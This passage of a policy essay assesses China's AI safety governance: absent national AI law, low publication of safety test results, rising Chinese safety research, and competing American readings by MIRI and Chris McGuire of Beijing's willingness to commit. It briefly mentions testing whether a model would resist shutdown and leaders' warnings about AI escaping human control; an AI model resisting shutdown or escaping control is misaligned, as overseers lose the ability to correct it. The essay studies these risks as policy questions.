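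Legislation has moved even more slowly. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that scholars have written several drafts of a national AI law while the government has published none. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests more broadly that academic debates have limited influence on policymaking. The record partly supports this. Experts have had more success with non-binding documents than with tests or laws that would slow developers down.

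Lee (2026) argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the people who worry about frontier risk have much less authority than the security agencies, which want control over information, and the industrial ministries, which want rapid adoption. A company that lets its chatbot produce politically sensitive content may lose its business, but it faces no comparable penalty for failing to test whether a model would resist shutdown. Sheehan says in ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories already have so many rules to follow that they add little voluntary testing, and that their tests for frontier risks are far below the American level.

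Published results are certainly rare. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main findings:

- 31 releases had published safety results for that specific model.
- Only 9 had them at or before launch.
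- For 813, the researchers found no safety disclosure at all.

The figures include many models released before the companies made any safety commitments, and they count a small update the same as a new flagship. They also measure only what companies publish, and companies may test in private. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek does this. But CAICT had promised to put the commitments into practice partly through disclosure, and these totals show little disclosure.

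Binding rules have achieved more in some areas. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that Chinese requirements on content labels and incident reporting gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western companies had on some measures.

Chinese research on frontier AI safety is growing too. Concordia AI has counted papers in the field for several years and released the 2026 edition of its report *State of AI Safety in China* in July. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) put the average at nearly 15 papers a month. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives later Concordia counts of about 36 for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026. That is almost a fourfold increase in two years, though single months can be unusual. Most of the research groups are at universities, so the count is better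 evidence of what scientists care about than of what companies do before a launch.

Companies have recently shown some signs of internal change. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI reported on a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on using Kimi for cyberattacks. A staged release is more convincing evidence of change than a pledge because the company gives up some speed and some users.

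### MIRI's hope and McGuire's doubt

Two American readings of Chinese policy show how much the conclusion depends on the evidence chosen. The hopeful one, a compilation by MIRI, collects statements since 2017 in which Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists warn about AI or call for cooperation. In one, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

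The compilation shows that senior officials have warned publicly about uncontrolled AI for years, before both foreign and Chinese audiences. An American negotiator could quote these warnings back to Beijing. The compilation does not show how typical they are, because MIRI chose them for being promising. It omits, for instance, Chen Yixin's list of six risks, which does not include loss of control. Most of the official statements also required nothing of the officials who made them. Version 3.0 of the framework is among the better evidence, because Chinese standards may follow from it.

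MIRI's wording has become more careful. In its July 2026 version, MIRI introduced a quotation from Xi by saying he had warned that AI "could escape human control". The October version drops that comment but keeps the quotation, in which Xi calls for measures "to forestall loss of control". The difference is small, but readers of the earlier version might have thought Xi was making a prediction.

Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that Beijing would make serious commitments on AI safety or keep them. He cites the 2024 Geneva talks and China's record in arms control. McGuire writes that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington helped weaken the Soviet Union. He adds that China has never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nine months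 after that crisis, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

This is good evidence about agreements that would limit capabilities. A country that is behind will resist limits that could keep it there, whether on warheads or on AI models, and McGuire is probably right that Beijing would refuse such limits now. It is much weaker evidence about incident alerts or exchanges of testing methods, which would not affect who leads, and McGuire himself recommends a narrow dialogue. The Geneva meeting also lasted only a day and took place two years before Mythos and the accidents of 2026. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* accepts that Beijing may use talks as a cover for complaints about export controls, but notes that Beijing has since become more attentive to AI's risks.

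Two former American officials disagree about how much Beijing wanted the Geneva meeting. McGuire writes that the Chinese government "has long sought such a dialogue", which fits his view that it wanted a way to get American technology. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave the Americans "the cold shoulder" and agreed only when it saw little downside. If Gewirtz is right, Beijing may have used the meeting to complain about chips without having sought it for that purpose. McGuire also served on the council, so neither account is obviously better informed.

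The two readings conflict less than they seem to. MIRI's quotations concern whether Chinese leaders are worried about AI and willing to talk, while McGuire's evidence concerns whether they would accept a restriction. A government could sincerely worry about losing control of AI and still refuse to slow down while it is behind. Sheehan quotes a Party saying often used by Chinese policy advisers, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

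TC260's next standards could help show which reading is right. If Beijing made Chinese companies test for loss of control before release, and held back models that failed, it would be accepting a real disadvantage while still behind, which would be unexpected if McGuire is right. If the standards cover only leaks and forbidden content, or Chinese negotiators ask for chips in return for testing, his reading will look stronger.
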